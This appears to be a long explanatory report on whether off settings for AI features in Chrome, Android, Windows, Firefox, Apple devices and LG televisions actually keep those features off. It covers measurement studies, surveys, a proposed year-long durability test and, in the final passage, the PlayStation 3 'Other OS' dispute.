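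In Hanff's profile, the flag that starts the background download and the flag that reveals the settings section belonged to the same staged release. He concludes that the installation begins before the user has anywhere to refuse it. The flags suggest instead that the download and the setting were meant to arrive together, but the practical result is much the same. An owner has no reason to open the settings page on the day the new section appears, and the file can be in place within 15 minutes.

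Kerns reports that by August, Google had updated its help page to say that deleting the files by hand neither disables the features nor prevents later downloads, while turning off "On-device AI" under Settings > System does both. With the features off, Chrome was listed at about 1.5 gigabytes in total on Kerns's Mac, too little to include the model, which is good evidence that the switch removes the file. Whether the setting will hold in every future version of Chrome depends on Google keeping its promise.

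Turning off the switch also turns off the AI part of Chrome's scam detection, which an owner might want to keep, although TechRadar found it unclear how much the AI version adds to the ordinary one. The switch does not remove Chrome's most visible AI feature, the "AI Mode" button in the address bar, which Chrome 147 displayed in Hanff's tests. The button sends each query to Google's servers and never uses Gemini Nano, although it looks like an obvious use for a model on the computer. An owner who wants neither the button nor the model therefore has to turn off AI Mode and delete the model separately.

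Two weeks before his report on Chrome, Hanff had described the same behaviour in Claude Desktop, the computer app for Anthropic's chatbot. It wrote a configuration file into seven other browsers to register their connection with the app. The file was only about 350 bytes, but as with weights.bin, deleting it did not remove it for good, because the app wrote it again the next time it started.

Hanff also argues that the Chrome download breaks European privacy law because Google never asked for consent.

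### Features outside the old setting: Gemini on Android

In July 2025 Google changed what its "Gemini Apps Activity" setting covered on Android phones, although no program or file returned. In June it had emailed users that from July 7 Gemini would help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities, whether the setting was on or off. Utilities opens apps, sets alarms, controls phone settings, and checks and replies to messages. The wording alarmed people who had turned the setting off. Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) described users who could not tell whether Gemini would get into these apps although they had opted out.

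Much of the alarm came from the name of the setting, Gemini Apps Activity. According to 9to5Google, it determines whether Google saves a user's prompts in an activity log. If it is on, Google uses the conversations to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. If it is off, Google still keeps conversations for up to 72 hours. Before July 2025, turning it off also stopped Gemini from placing calls or sending messages, so someone who had noticed this could reasonably have used it to turn off those functions.

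Google told Android Authority (2025) that the change helped users by letting them make calls, send messages and set timers through Gemini without Google keeping a history of their conversations. That is an improvement for anyone who had turned the history off for privacy but still wanted a working voice assistant, and Android Authority agreed.

For owners who did not want Gemini in these apps, the effect of the change depended on which setting they had used. Gemini has a separate switch for each of the four connections, in the profile menu under Apps. 9to5Google reported from Google's email that connections users had already turned off there would stay off. But the change made the functions available to owners who had blocked them only through the activity setting, which comes close to reactivating them. Not everyone had received the email when 9to5Google wrote.

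According to Neowin's *Google can now read your WhatsApp messages, here's how to stop it*, Google promises that Gemini cannot normally read or summarise WhatsApp messages, but it may view them through the Utilities connection. The headline therefore overstates the change, though an owner who wants Gemini to have no contact with WhatsApp has to turn off both the WhatsApp and Utilities connections.

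Google has since renamed the activity setting, and Which? (2025) called it "Keep activity" in its October guide. The guide warns that owners may also have given Gemini access to information in other Google apps without realising it.

In August 2026, Google emailed users that it would start removing Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, from Android phones on September 4. Owners who did not want Gemini had been able to keep Assistant through an option in the Gemini app's account menu. Sharma (2026) reported in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* that the removal would take several weeks and that nobody would be able to switch back afterwards.

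Li (2026) reported in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* that the option was disappearing widely by September 28. Simons (2026) reported in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* that it was missing the next day from the Samsung, POCO and vivo phones checked after updating the Google app.

Assistant was Google's option for voice commands without a generative model, and no setting could keep it once Google withdrew it. Apple at least kept Siri Classic in version 27. Google offered no equivalent in its email, so owners who refuse Gemini can no longer use Google to set a timer by voice. Google did give a month's notice and a date, while Apple gave neither to the owners whose features came back in 2025.

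A similar problem arose when Microsoft merged its Copilot apps. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the Microsoft 365 Copilot app would become a single app for work and personal accounts, called Microsoft Copilot, and would reach Windows computers from mid-September. It said existing policies would keep working, with one exception. Some organisations had set Recall to leave the old Microsoft Copilot app out of its screen snapshots, and administrators have to set that filter again because it does not carry over to the new app.

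The new app can also get past blocks that owners improvised against the old one. Topedia's *How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users* (2026) describes a trial on one computer by Tobias Asböck, a systems engineer. The new app came through the updater of Microsoft's Edge browser rather than the Microsoft Store, and its process was called copilotapp.exe instead of M365Copilot.exe, so a block on the old name would not stop it. However, Asböck's instructions call for a forced installation on computers that have neither Copilot app, which suggests that, at least in the trial, the merger did not by itself bring Copilot to people who had removed both.

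### A tile that owners could not delete: Copilot on LG televisions

In December 2025 an update to webOS, the operating system of LG's televisions, put a Microsoft Copilot tile on the home screen beside apps such as Netflix. An owner posted a picture of it on Reddit and complained that it could not be deleted. The post drew more than 3,000 comments, according to Tom's Guide's *LG smart TVs just got an AI 'upgrade' that's impossible to remove*. LG and Samsung had announced at the CES trade fair in January 2025 that they would bring Copilot to their televisions, and Samsung had already done so. LG's customers were angry that the tile arrived on sets they already owned, and that they could delete other apps but not this one.

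Engadget's *LG quietly added an unremovable Microsoft Copilot app to TVs* (2025) reports that two staff members found the Copilot tile on their own LG televisions, a 2022 OLED model and a 2023 model. Both could hide it from the home screen but not remove it. A colleague who also owned a 2022 LG OLED did not have the tile, and Engadget guessed that different privacy settings might explain this. Three televisions are too few to test that guess, but the two with the tile confirm that LG's update had reached models two or three years old.

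Within days, LG told Tom's Hardware that the tile was not an app but "a shortcut icon to enhance customer accessibility and convenience". Selecting it opens Microsoft's website in the television's browser, and the microphone works only if the owner consents. If LG's description is accurate, the update installed no assistant or model, and the word "unremovable" in the headlines applied to an icon. Deleting the icon would then remove very little, since anyone could still open the Copilot website in the browser.

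LG nevertheless accepted the complaint about the icon and promised to "take steps to allow users to delete" it. The company gave no timeline, according to MobileSyrup's *LG walks back unremovable Microsoft Copilot on TVs* (2025). In *LG will let you remove Microsoft Copilot from your smart TV*, ConsumerAffairs expected the option to come with a future update. If so, owners who had stopped updating their televisions to avoid further additions would have to install another update to remove the icon. LG did not say in its statement whether a later version of webOS could put the icon back.

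## What makers' own documents promise about off settings

Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple have published more about their off settings than LG did about its icon, in help pages, policy manuals and answers to administrators. An owner needs to know who is allowed to use each setting, what it leaves out, whether it covers features added later, whether it lasts through updates, and whether it deletes the model.

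### Firefox: one switch for present and later features

Mozilla released Firefox 148 on February 24, 2026, with a settings page called AI Controls, according to The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). The page lists five features: web page translation, descriptions of images in PDF files, suggested names for tab groups, previews of a link's key points, and a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude.

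Each AI feature in Firefox is Available, Enabled or Blocked. A Firefox product manager, posting as stef, explained these settings on Mozilla's forum in *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*. When a feature is Available, the user can see it and Firefox may suggest it, but nothing runs or downloads. When it is Enabled, the user has opted in, and Firefox downloads the model the first time the user needs it. Blocking a feature deletes the model and cancels the opt-in. A fresh copy of Firefox therefore contains none of these models, but many people in the thread still objected to being asked at all.

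The master switch, "Block AI enhancements", allows exceptions. Someone who wants only translation can turn on the switch and then set translation back to Available or Enabled, and features added later will still be blocked. If someone instead blocks the five features one by one without turning on the master switch, any feature added later will appear as Available.

Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* promises that once users set their preferences, "they stay in place across updates". It makes no such promise about reinstalling the browser or signing in on a second computer.

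The switch covers less than its name suggests:

- **Websites.** Firefox does not control what a site sends, so Google's AI summaries still appear above search results.
- **Search engines.** A user in stef's thread found the AI search engine Perplexity still on offer days after turning on the switch, and had not added it. This fits Mozilla's rule that search engines are outside the controls, but the user could not tell whether it was a bug.
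- **Extensions.** The switch affects extensions that use Firefox's own AI. Mozilla warns that extensions can still use outside AI services.
- **Phones.** The February announcement covers the desktop browser. Mozilla later added a setting that blocks future AI features to Firefox for Android, at first only in Nightly, its test version.

Some users suspected that the switch only hid AI features. According to the settings page, users "won't see" AI enhancements, and Meem55 pointed out in *Is AI Block a cosmetic trick?* that not seeing a feature is different from not having it. The product manager replied that the switch also deletes downloaded models and removes opt-ins. The AI code remains part of Firefox, which is why some people in the other thread were leaving for browsers without it.

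Nobody appears to have reported publicly that a blocked Firefox feature came back after an update. This is stronger evidence than a lack of reports usually is, because people who use the switch watch for this and readily complain on Mozilla's forum. However, it covers less than a year.

There was one known failure before the release. Mardak reported in *blocking chatbot should also hide page entrypoint* that blocking the chatbot left its entry in a menu for web pages, because a separate internal setting controlled that menu. Mozilla fixed this within about a day. The bug shows that a master switch works only if developers connect it to every setting that each feature uses, and do so again for each new feature.

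### Microsoft: removing Copilot under three conditions

Microsoft's policy for removing Copilot has a promising name, RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp. When it first appeared in a preview of Windows in January, Neowin (2026) called its implementation "very strange". According to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), administrators have had it since April 14, 2026, as part of that month's security update. The policy uninstalls the Microsoft Copilot app only if all three of these conditions hold:

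- The computer also has the Microsoft 365 Copilot app.
- The user did not install Microsoft Copilot.
- Nobody has opened Microsoft Copilot in the last 28 days.

Microsoft says the aim is to have a single Copilot app on each device. The policy therefore removes a duplicate, and every computer on which it works still has Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Suppose a firm wants no AI assistants on its laptops. Its administrator has uninstalled Microsoft 365 Copilot, but a Windows update has installed Microsoft Copilot. When the administrator turns the policy on, it has no effect, because its first condition requires Microsoft 365 Copilot to be installed.

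A second laptop has both apps, and the administrator turns on the policy on June 1. An employee opened Microsoft Copilot on May 20, so the app stays until at least the middle of June. Newer keyboards have a Copilot key, which opens Copilot unless someone has assigned it to another app. If the employee accidentally presses that key on June 10 and it opens the same app, the 28 days start again and the app stays into July.

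Microsoft notes in its policy manual that users can reinstall the app after it has been removed. Microsoft also promised that existing policies would survive the merger of the two Copilot apps, but the first condition is now hard to interpret because the policy's description refers to two separate apps, one of which has since taken the other's name.

The policy applies to the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, from version 25H2. Owners of Windows Home can try to imitate it by adding a value to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Office Watch's *Windows 11 Can Now Uninstall Copilot* gives the steps, but warns that Microsoft does not support them on Home and might block them. It says Copilot will probably stay away afterwards, but that this is "not guaranteed".

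Before the policy existed, administrators had trouble removing the app. Houlton (2025), in *Removing Copilot*, described preparing a master image, an installation that an organisation copies onto many computers. A security rule required that a search for Copilot packages find nothing, but none of the removal commands achieved this. A month later, a moderator on Microsoft's forum suggested blocking the app with AppLocker, which would have disabled Copilot without uninstalling it, so the computer would still have failed the test.

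Microsoft also has a more general policy for removing preinstalled apps. According to Microsoft (2025), the policy is available only on Enterprise and Education editions, and administrators can remove only apps on Microsoft's list.

### Recall and the other Windows features

Recall, which saves snapshots of the screen, is easier to remove than Copilot because Microsoft built it as an optional component. If an administrator disables the policy "Allow Recall to be enabled", Windows deletes Recall's files and any saved snapshots, and completes the removal at the next restart. Microsoft also publishes a command that lets a user delete the files where an administrator has allowed Recall. The policy is probably the better protection against Recall's return because it remains in force, while the command acts only once.

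Administrators can forbid Recall on managed devices, but they cannot start saving snapshots without the employee's consent. On a private Copilot+ PC, Microsoft's label for computers with a fast AI processor, Recall is present from the start but saves nothing until the owner opts in.

Private owners can also remove Recall, though less conveniently. Windows Latest's *Disable and remove Recall AI from Windows 11* (2025) explains that Windows Home lacks the Group Policy Editor, the program for setting such policies. That program only writes a value into the registry, so owners can write the same value themselves. But Microsoft does not list Home among the editions the policy supports, so these owners rely on an undocumented effect.

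None of this affects the rest of Windows. Microsoft's manual has separate policies for Click to Do, which analyses what is on the screen, for AI search in the Settings app, and for each of three image functions in Paint. Setting all of these policies does not cover features added later.

### Edge: a switch in testing

Microsoft's Edge browser spreads its AI settings over several pages, and Pureinfotech's *Firefox makes turning off AI easy, something Edge doesn’t yet* found no single switch for them. Some settings can also become obsolete. Jungco's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* reports that in May 2026 Microsoft ended Copilot Mode, a separate mode for AI browsing, and built the tools into the ordinary browser, so owners who had refused the mode had refused something that no longer existed.

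The switch that Microsoft began testing in October 2026 is narrower than Firefox's. Brink (2026), in *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge*, found it in Edge 158 under "Copilot and AI", where it is named "On-device AI" and is off by default. Its scope is still unclear, because Microsoft says beside the switch only that features using these models "might not work" when it is off. The owner also can't tell whether Edge will delete a model it has already downloaded. The name suggests that cloud features such as the Copilot chatbot will keep running.

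Administrators already had more precise tools. Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome* describes a policy, which advanced users can also set, that stops both browsers from downloading AI models. Microsoft's *Configure and manage connected experiences with Edge Connected Feature Control (CFC)* announced one policy for cloud and AI features in the business version of Edge, including translation, writing help and automatic tab groups. This policy comes closer to a master switch than anything Microsoft offers private users of Edge.

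### Apple: restrictions for supervised devices

Apple removed its master switch in version 27, but organisations can still turn off many features by sending restrictions to their devices from a management service. Most restrictions on AI features work only on supervised devices, which an organisation controls more closely, usually because it owns them. The supervised-only restrictions include those on page summaries in Safari, suggested replies in Mail and reports on Apple Intelligence. Apple allows features by default, so a new one is available until an administrator restricts it.

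Far fewer of these controls are available on personal phones. When Apple Intelligence first came out, Microsoft told customers that Intune, its device management service, had no such controls for employees' own iPhones and iPads. This has changed little. *Intelligence Settings*, the manual for Relution, another management service, describes a newer configuration for iOS 26.4 and later that replaces many of the older restrictions. The configuration covers features such as Writing Tools, image generation and on-device dictation, but it does not work on phones that employees have enrolled as their own.

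The US Defense Department has not vetted Apple Intelligence and requires its features to be off until it knows more. But the rule reproduced in Tenable's *Apple iOS/iPadOS 26 must disable Apple Intelligence feature* covers only Genmoji, Apple's generated emoji, and works only on supervised devices, which shows how much work this system creates for an organisation that wants everything off.

In the thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, Apple confirmed that organisations cannot limit Apple Intelligence to on-device features. It also promised that later test versions would add more controls for Siri AI and for Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows. Testers therefore received these features before the full set of controls.

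### Administrators and private owners

| Setting | Later features | Promise about updates | Deletes files | Who may use it | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox master switch | Covered | Yes | Downloaded models | Any desktop user | Websites, search engines, outside AI in extensions |
| Copilot removal policy | Not covered | None | One app, under three conditions | Administrators, not on Home | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
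| Recall policy | Not covered | None | Recall and its snapshots | Administrators, not on Home | All other Windows AI features |
| Edge "On-device AI" | Unclear | None | Unclear | Users of the test version | Probably cloud features |
| Apple restrictions | Not covered | None | Unclear | Mostly administrators of supervised devices | A limit to on-device AI |

Only administrators can change the strongest settings on Windows and Apple devices, though a private owner can sometimes act as one. Windows Pro includes the policy editor, and Apple Configurator, a free Mac program, can apply some restrictions to Apple devices, though many of these work only on supervised devices. Most people who buy a laptop or phone for themselves will not use either tool.

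Firefox reverses the pattern, since anyone can use the master switch in its settings. Mozilla found in pre-release tests that organisations' policies could block the other features but not the image descriptions in PDF files, which ordinary users could turn off.

Administrators' tools also do little for the person holding the device. A firm's ability to block Copilot gives employees no additional way to refuse it if the firm allows it.

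### What a written promise is worth

Owners can check whether a company keeps a written promise. Anyone can turn on Firefox's switch, confirm that the models are gone, install the next update and look again. If a blocked feature has come back, Mozilla has broken its promise, whatever the cause. If Apple had made a similar promise, owners could have shown that its reactivations of early 2025 broke it, even without knowing whether they were a bug or a decision.

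A maker's promise is not evidence that the software behaves as described. For example, a menu entry remained in Firefox despite its chatbot block, which Mozilla had not intended. Because Mozilla develops Firefox in public, outsiders could read the bug report and the fix. With Windows or Edge, they can mostly only observe what the program does.

Official documents can also contradict themselves. Microsoft's description of its Recall policy states that Recall is disabled on managed devices if nobody sets the policy, but the table below it lists the default value as "Recall is available". In its guide for administrators, Microsoft states that Recall is removed from managed devices by default. An administrator has to check an actual computer to find out which is right.

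Promises about later features are the hardest to check because nobody can test them until the features arrive. Mozilla's *Firefox offers AI controls to opt out of upcoming and current AI features* (September 2026) repeated the promise to block future features and presented Smart Window as the browser's "most integrated AI experience". Smart Window was not among the five features from February, so people who turned on the master switch then can now check whether Firefox offers it to them.

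## What measurements and user studies show about settings turned off

Researchers have tested off settings more systematically than owners can, by turning off a function and recording what the device does. Most of these studies concern tracking, microphones and data collection rather than generative AI, so they are only indirect evidence about AI features. They are still useful because the same companies make both kinds of setting and often put them in the same menus.

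### Televisions that stopped sending

*Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of an off setting on a household device. It studied automatic content recognition, which identifies what a television is showing. The television captures frames or sound from what is playing, reduces them to a short fingerprint and sends it to a server, which checks it against a library of known programmes and advertisements. Makers use the results to sort viewers into groups for advertisers.

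The team connected Samsung and LG televisions in the UK and the US to Wi-Fi access points that recorded all their traffic. A script turned each television on, ran one of six activities for an hour and turned the set off again. The activities included leaving the set on its home page, watching broadcast channels, streaming Netflix or YouTube, and using the television as a screen for a laptop or games console. The researchers repeated each activity signed in and signed out, with tracking accepted and with tracking refused, for a total of 96 combinations.

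When the researchers accepted tracking, the LG set contacted its recognition server every 15 seconds and the Samsung set did so every minute. In the UK, the LG set exchanged about 4.8 megabytes with the server while showing broadcast television, and nearly as much while showing the picture from a laptop or console. After the researchers opted out, neither brand contacted the recognition servers in either country. Signing in or out made no difference.

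This is good evidence that the settings worked, though the method has gaps. The team could not read the encrypted traffic, so they identified recognition servers by the letters "acr" in their names. They supported this by checking that the contacts were regular and ended after the opt-out. They would have missed fingerprints sent to a server with an unrelated name. An hour of observation would catch a system that reports every minute, but could miss one that saves its data and sends it once a day.

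To opt out, the researchers changed eleven settings on the LG TV and six on the Samsung, all together before each opted-out test. One of the LG settings was called "AI recommendation", but the team measured only recognition traffic, so their result does not show whether the AI recommendations stopped too.

Anselmi and colleagues suggest applying their approach to Microsoft's Recall. Network traffic would be a poor test of it, because Microsoft says that Recall stores and analyses its screen snapshots on the computer. Recall could therefore keep running without sending any data after its owner had turned it off. The same is true of Gemini Nano in Chrome. Recorded traffic can prove that a device is sending data, but not that an on-device feature is off.

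The team also did not retest the televisions after a software update. Their scripts are public, so other researchers could repeat the same hour of viewing after each update.

### Phones, websites and mute buttons

Phones did worse than the televisions. *Mobile Handset Privacy*, a 2021 study by Douglas Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, compared what an iPhone and a Google Pixel send to their makers. Leith decrypted the traffic so he could read its contents as well as see where it went. Both phones sent telemetry (technical data about the device and its use) even though the user had explicitly opted out. Even when idle, they contacted Apple or Google every 4.5 minutes on average.

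Leith has continued this work on newer software. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (Leith, October 2026) covers cookies, advertising and tracking in Apple's store. A companion paper from the same month, *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, covers location data.

Opting out on websites works only in part. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) measured what publishers' sites load before and after a visitor opts out of the sale and sharing of personal data, including tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit to an advertiser. Depending on how the visitor opted out, 57 to 64 percent of publishers loaded fewer pixels, and 5 to 7 percent loaded none. The other 29 to 38 percent loaded at least as many as before. A test that checked only whether the opt-out had an effect would have counted most of the sites as successes, although the majority still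 tracked the visitor.

A feature can also keep running without sending the data the user fears it sends. For *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), Yang and colleagues used tools that follow data through a running program to trace sound from the microphone through video-conferencing apps to the network. While the user was muted, some apps monitored the microphone continuously and others checked it periodically. One app sent statistics about the sound to its servers. Using only these statistics, the researchers trained a classifier that identified which of six background activities, such as cooking or typing, was taking place with 82 percent accuracy. A recording of encrypted traffic would have shown that this app was sending something, but the researchers had to trace data inside the apps to find that the others were still monitoring the microphone.

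*Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) describes research in which many smart speaker owners did not trust the mute button, even on designs where it does cut off the microphone. Many turn the speaker off when they want to be sure the microphone is off.

Turning a phone off is less certain, because its battery can keep parts of it running. In *Evil Never Sleeps*, Classen and colleagues (2022) analyzed the software that controls the wireless chips in recent iPhones and found that some chips stay on in a low-power mode after shutdown. Apple uses this mode to let owners locate a lost phone and to keep digital car keys and travel cards working when the battery is nearly empty. The researchers also showed that someone able to alter the Bluetooth chip's built-in software could make it run malicious code while the phone appeared to be off.

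No AI model runs in this mode, so the study is not evidence that AI features survive a shutdown. Its method is relevant because Classen and colleagues examined the firmware and established what the chips can do when the phone is off. Network measurement could only have shown what one phone sent during the test.

### Whether owners can find the setting

The researchers in all of these experiments knew which settings to change. In *Privacy of Default Apps in Apple's Mobile Ecosystem*, Bourdoucen and Lindqvist (2024) studied whether ordinary owners can change the right settings. They examined eight apps and functions that come with Apple devices, including Siri, Safari, FaceTime and Location Services.

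The researchers first read Apple's documentation and then mapped the settings themselves, factory-resetting their test devices before trying each sequence of choices. An earlier version of the paper, *Systematic Evaluation and User Study of Privacy of Default Apps* (2022), reports that Siri's settings took more than nine steps and Safari's more than twelve. Apple explained some of Siri's controls in documentation sections about other functions.

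Siri's setup screen was also misleading. A new owner who chose "Set Up Later in Settings" could reasonably assume that Siri was off, but it kept learning from the owner's use of other apps. Apple left the "Set Up Later" button off the Apple Intelligence setup screen in 2025.

The researchers then interviewed 15 people about their own devices. Participants did not know how to turn off data sharing in these apps, and some were surprised to find functions on by default. Bourdoucen and Lindqvist conclude that users could not stop the apps from accessing their personal information. One reason is that Apple offers no setting for some of the data, so even an expert could not have blocked all access. In HIIT's *Keeping your data from Apple is harder than expected*, Lindqvist describes the apps as "glued to the platform".

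Fifteen interviews can show what goes wrong but not how often. The researchers mapped iOS 14 and macOS 10.15, which came out years before Apple Intelligence. A 2019 experiment by Ramokapane and colleagues, summarised in the preprint, found similar problems on iPhones and Android phones. The experimenters reset the phones, turned on location services, advertising tracking and usage reports, and asked people to turn these settings off. Participants struggled to find them, and some gave up or searched the internet for a quick fix.

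The difficulty looks smaller when people rate it themselves. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,146 US adults about problems with their main television, and 11 percent of television owners said that the settings menu was difficult to find. But people also need to know which smart TV system their set uses to follow most instructions for turning something off, and only 55 percent of all respondents knew. People who have never looked for a setting also cannot report that it was hard to find.

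*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) used interviews and a survey to find out what 37 Windows 7 users wanted their computers to do and what they thought was happening, and compared the answers with the computers' logs. Of the 37, 28 had misunderstood something about their own computer, and more than half could not manage it the way they intended. If the same holds for AI features, many owners who believe they have turned a feature off are wrong, and a survey alone would not reveal the mistake.

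### Refusing the update instead

Owners who cannot turn off a feature may decline the update that adds it. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014), in *Betrayed By Updates*, interviewed Windows users without technical training and found that a bad experience with one update, even just a changed interface, led people to decline later ones, even when those were important for security. The interviewees also avoided updates because they found it hard to judge what an update was for, or because the program already worked.

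An unwanted assistant that arrives with a security update resembles the experiences the interviewees described. Some guides to avoiding AI now advise turning off automatic updates, which would have the same result. The study is twelve years old and cannot show how many people refuse updates because of AI. Private owners also have fewer ways to refuse updates on Windows 11 than they had on Windows 7. But the study gives a security argument for letting owners accept fixes without new features, a separation that some laws now address.

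### How many people want AI off

Survey companies have asked about AI in devices in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Verasight's *What people want from AI search summaries* has one of the clearest questions: "If Google let you turn AI summaries off, would you…" The company put it to 1,509 US adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points:

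| What respondents would do | Share |
|---|---|
| Switch the summaries off completely | 21.6% |
| Switch them off only for certain searches | 28.4% |
| Leave them on everywhere | 24.6% |
| Undecided | 25.3% |

Half would therefore use an off setting at least some of the time, but only about a fifth want the summaries gone. The question was about a website feature, so it doesn't directly measure attitudes to assistants on phones or models stored on laptops, which owners might mind more or less.

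Two other surveys relate more directly to devices. Circana's *Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don't Want It* (2026) reports that 86 percent of US adults knew of AI in smartphones and other devices, and that 35 percent were not interested in having it on theirs. Many said that their devices already did what they needed. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* summarises a YouGov poll for the technology site ZDNET and Aberdeen Research, in which 31 percent of US adults said they would drop a product entirely if they could not turn off its AI assistant. They were predicting their own behaviour and may not follow through.

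By June 2026, 1 percent of Firefox users had turned off the browser's AI features with its master switch, and another 3 percent had turned off some of them, according to The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. The Next Web concluded that people wanted the option but didn't want to use it.

That conclusion goes too far. Firefox's AI features start only after the user accepts them, so someone who never wants AI can mostly avoid it by ignoring them. People would probably use a switch more on a device where the features are already running. Many Firefox users may also not know the switch exists. One percent of around 200 million monthly users is still about 2 million people.

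*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from Pew Research Center, has the best recent sample, 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026. It found that about 35 percent had a smart speaker and 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. These figures do not measure demand for an off setting, because a person can think AI is advancing too quickly and still like their smart speaker. The most useful survey would put a question like Verasight's to a sample like Pew's, asking whether people want the AI features on their own phones turned off permanently.

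### The missing test of durability

Each device experiment describes a setting at only one time. To learn whether AI features stay off, researchers would have to turn them off on many devices and check them after every update for a year. No published study appears to have done this. The closest tests, by journalists and developers after Apple's updates of early 2025, covered only a handful of devices.

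A year is a sensible length for a test because it normally includes one major version of a phone's operating system and about twelve monthly updates. If each monthly update had a 2 percent chance of turning a feature back on, the chance of this happening at least once in twelve updates would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21 percent. An experiment that checked each device after a single update would probably make the setting look reliable, even though the feature would turn back on for about one owner in five within the year.

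The number of devices matters for the same reason. If an update turns the feature back on in a share *p* of devices, the chance of seeing this at least once among *n* devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers need 59 devices for a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that affects 5 percent of devices, and 299 for a fault that affects 1 percent. These figures assume that devices fail independently, but identical new laptops might all behave alike. Researchers should therefore vary the models, countries and accounts, and include devices that have been through several earlier updates.

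Researchers would need three groups of devices. In the first, they turn the AI features off and install every update. In the second, they turn the features off, keep the devices online and install no updates, so that any change must come from the maker's servers. In the third, they never touch the AI settings, which shows when the maker changes a default. Without the third group, nobody could tell whether an update had overridden the off setting or had turned the feature on for everyone.

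After each update, and once a week in between, the researchers would restart every device and make five checks:

| Check | Method | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Photograph every AI setting | A switch that has moved, changed position or disappeared |
| Storage | List the model files and their sizes | A model that has downloaded again |
| Activity | Log running programs and the load on the processor | On-device features that send nothing |
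| Network | Record the traffic for an hour | Cloud features and renewed downloads |
| Use | Press the button, try the shortcut, speak the wake word | A feature that is hidden but still works |

The researchers need a fixed rule for responding to the welcome screens that appear after updates, since pressing "Continue" may have turned Apple Intelligence back on. They could refuse whenever a screen allows it, press the only button when it does not, and film every screen. Otherwise they might turn the feature back on themselves without noticing.

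Televisions would be the easiest place to begin, because the scripts from Anselmi and colleagues already control the sets and record their traffic. Phones are harder, partly because their makers encrypt the data the phones send. AI may reduce the work. The subtitle of Leith's location paper calls a language model an unreliable analyst but a useful toolmaker.

Laboratory tests would still miss some of what happens in people's homes, such as a family member changing a setting or settings syncing from a second device through a shared account. Volunteers could install a program that logs the AI settings on their own computers and answer a short survey each month, as in the Windows 7 study. Comparing the logs with the survey answers would help separate features that came back by themselves from those that somebody in the household had turned on.

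The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as failure. If they had begun a study in January 2026 with the Apple Intelligence switch turned off, they would have found in September that the switch no longer existed. If they had relied on Google Assistant to keep Gemini off a phone, they would have lost that option the same month. No setting flipped from "off" to "on" in either case, so a study that recorded only switch positions would miss these owners.

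## Disputes over products that makers changed or shut down after sale

As well as withdrawing Apple's master switch and Google Assistant, makers have removed functions from games consoles, smart-home hubs and speakers after selling them. Some owners took the maker to court or complained to a regulator. Most of these disputes have nothing to do with AI, but they are the best guide to how far a company may change a device it has already sold, and to what owners get if it goes too far.

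### How a tether works

A tethered device depends on its maker's servers or updates after the sale, which gives the maker several ways to change it. The maker can delete a function in an update, and the owner cannot restore it without the maker's signature. The maker can shut down a server that the device needs, so that the device stops working even though its software is unchanged. The maker can also require an update for another service, such as online play, so that owners who refuse the update lose that service.

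The buyer owns the hardware, uses the software under a licence and accesses the servers under separate terms of service. Many disputes depend on which of these the maker changed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, told companies in a blog post to ask, "Are you selling a device, a service, or both?" It also told them to consider whether customers were renting something for a fixed term or buying something they could rely on for the life of the device.

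Two works of legal scholarship explain why owners do badly in these disputes. In *The Tethered Economy* (2019), Chris Hoofnagle, Aniket Kesari and Aaron Perzanowski argue that tethering a product to its seller turns a sale into a continuing relationship in which the seller can enforce its terms through the product itself, without going to court. In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), Rebecca Crootof argues that contract law and tort law together protect companies that alter or disable devices remotely. The companies' terms limit what customers can claim, the implied warranties that cover goods are hard to apply to products that combine an object with a service, and a clause stating that the company may interfere with a device can defeat a claim for the resulting damage.

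### Linux on the PlayStation 3

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006 with a feature called "Other OS", which let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the feature, but assured owners of older consoles that they would keep it.

On March 29, 2010, Sony announced an update that would remove the ability to run Linux from PlayStation 3 consoles that had it, starting three days later. In PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware 3.21 Coming April 1st* (2010), the company cited "security concerns" without explaining them, though commenters connected the decision to recent news that someone had hacked the console. Owners who declined the update could no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, or play games and Blu-ray discs that required the new software, and they would miss all later improvements.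 Owners who accepted it lost access to any files they had stored under Linux. One commenter, who had paid for both Linux and online games, complained that Sony was "forcing me to surrender 50% of my use cases" either way.

The first class action followed within a month, and the court combined it with six others. Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, in 2011. The owners had compared Sony to a carmaker that disables the batteries in its hybrids after selling them. Seeborg thought a better comparison was a carmaker that runs an amusement park for its customers' cars and later admits hybrids only if their owners let it disable the battery. Owners who stay away still have a working hybrid. Seeborg wrote that the choice PS3 owners faced was hard, "but it was still a choice", since those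 who refused the update still had a console that could run Linux, and Sony had never promised to keep its network open to them.

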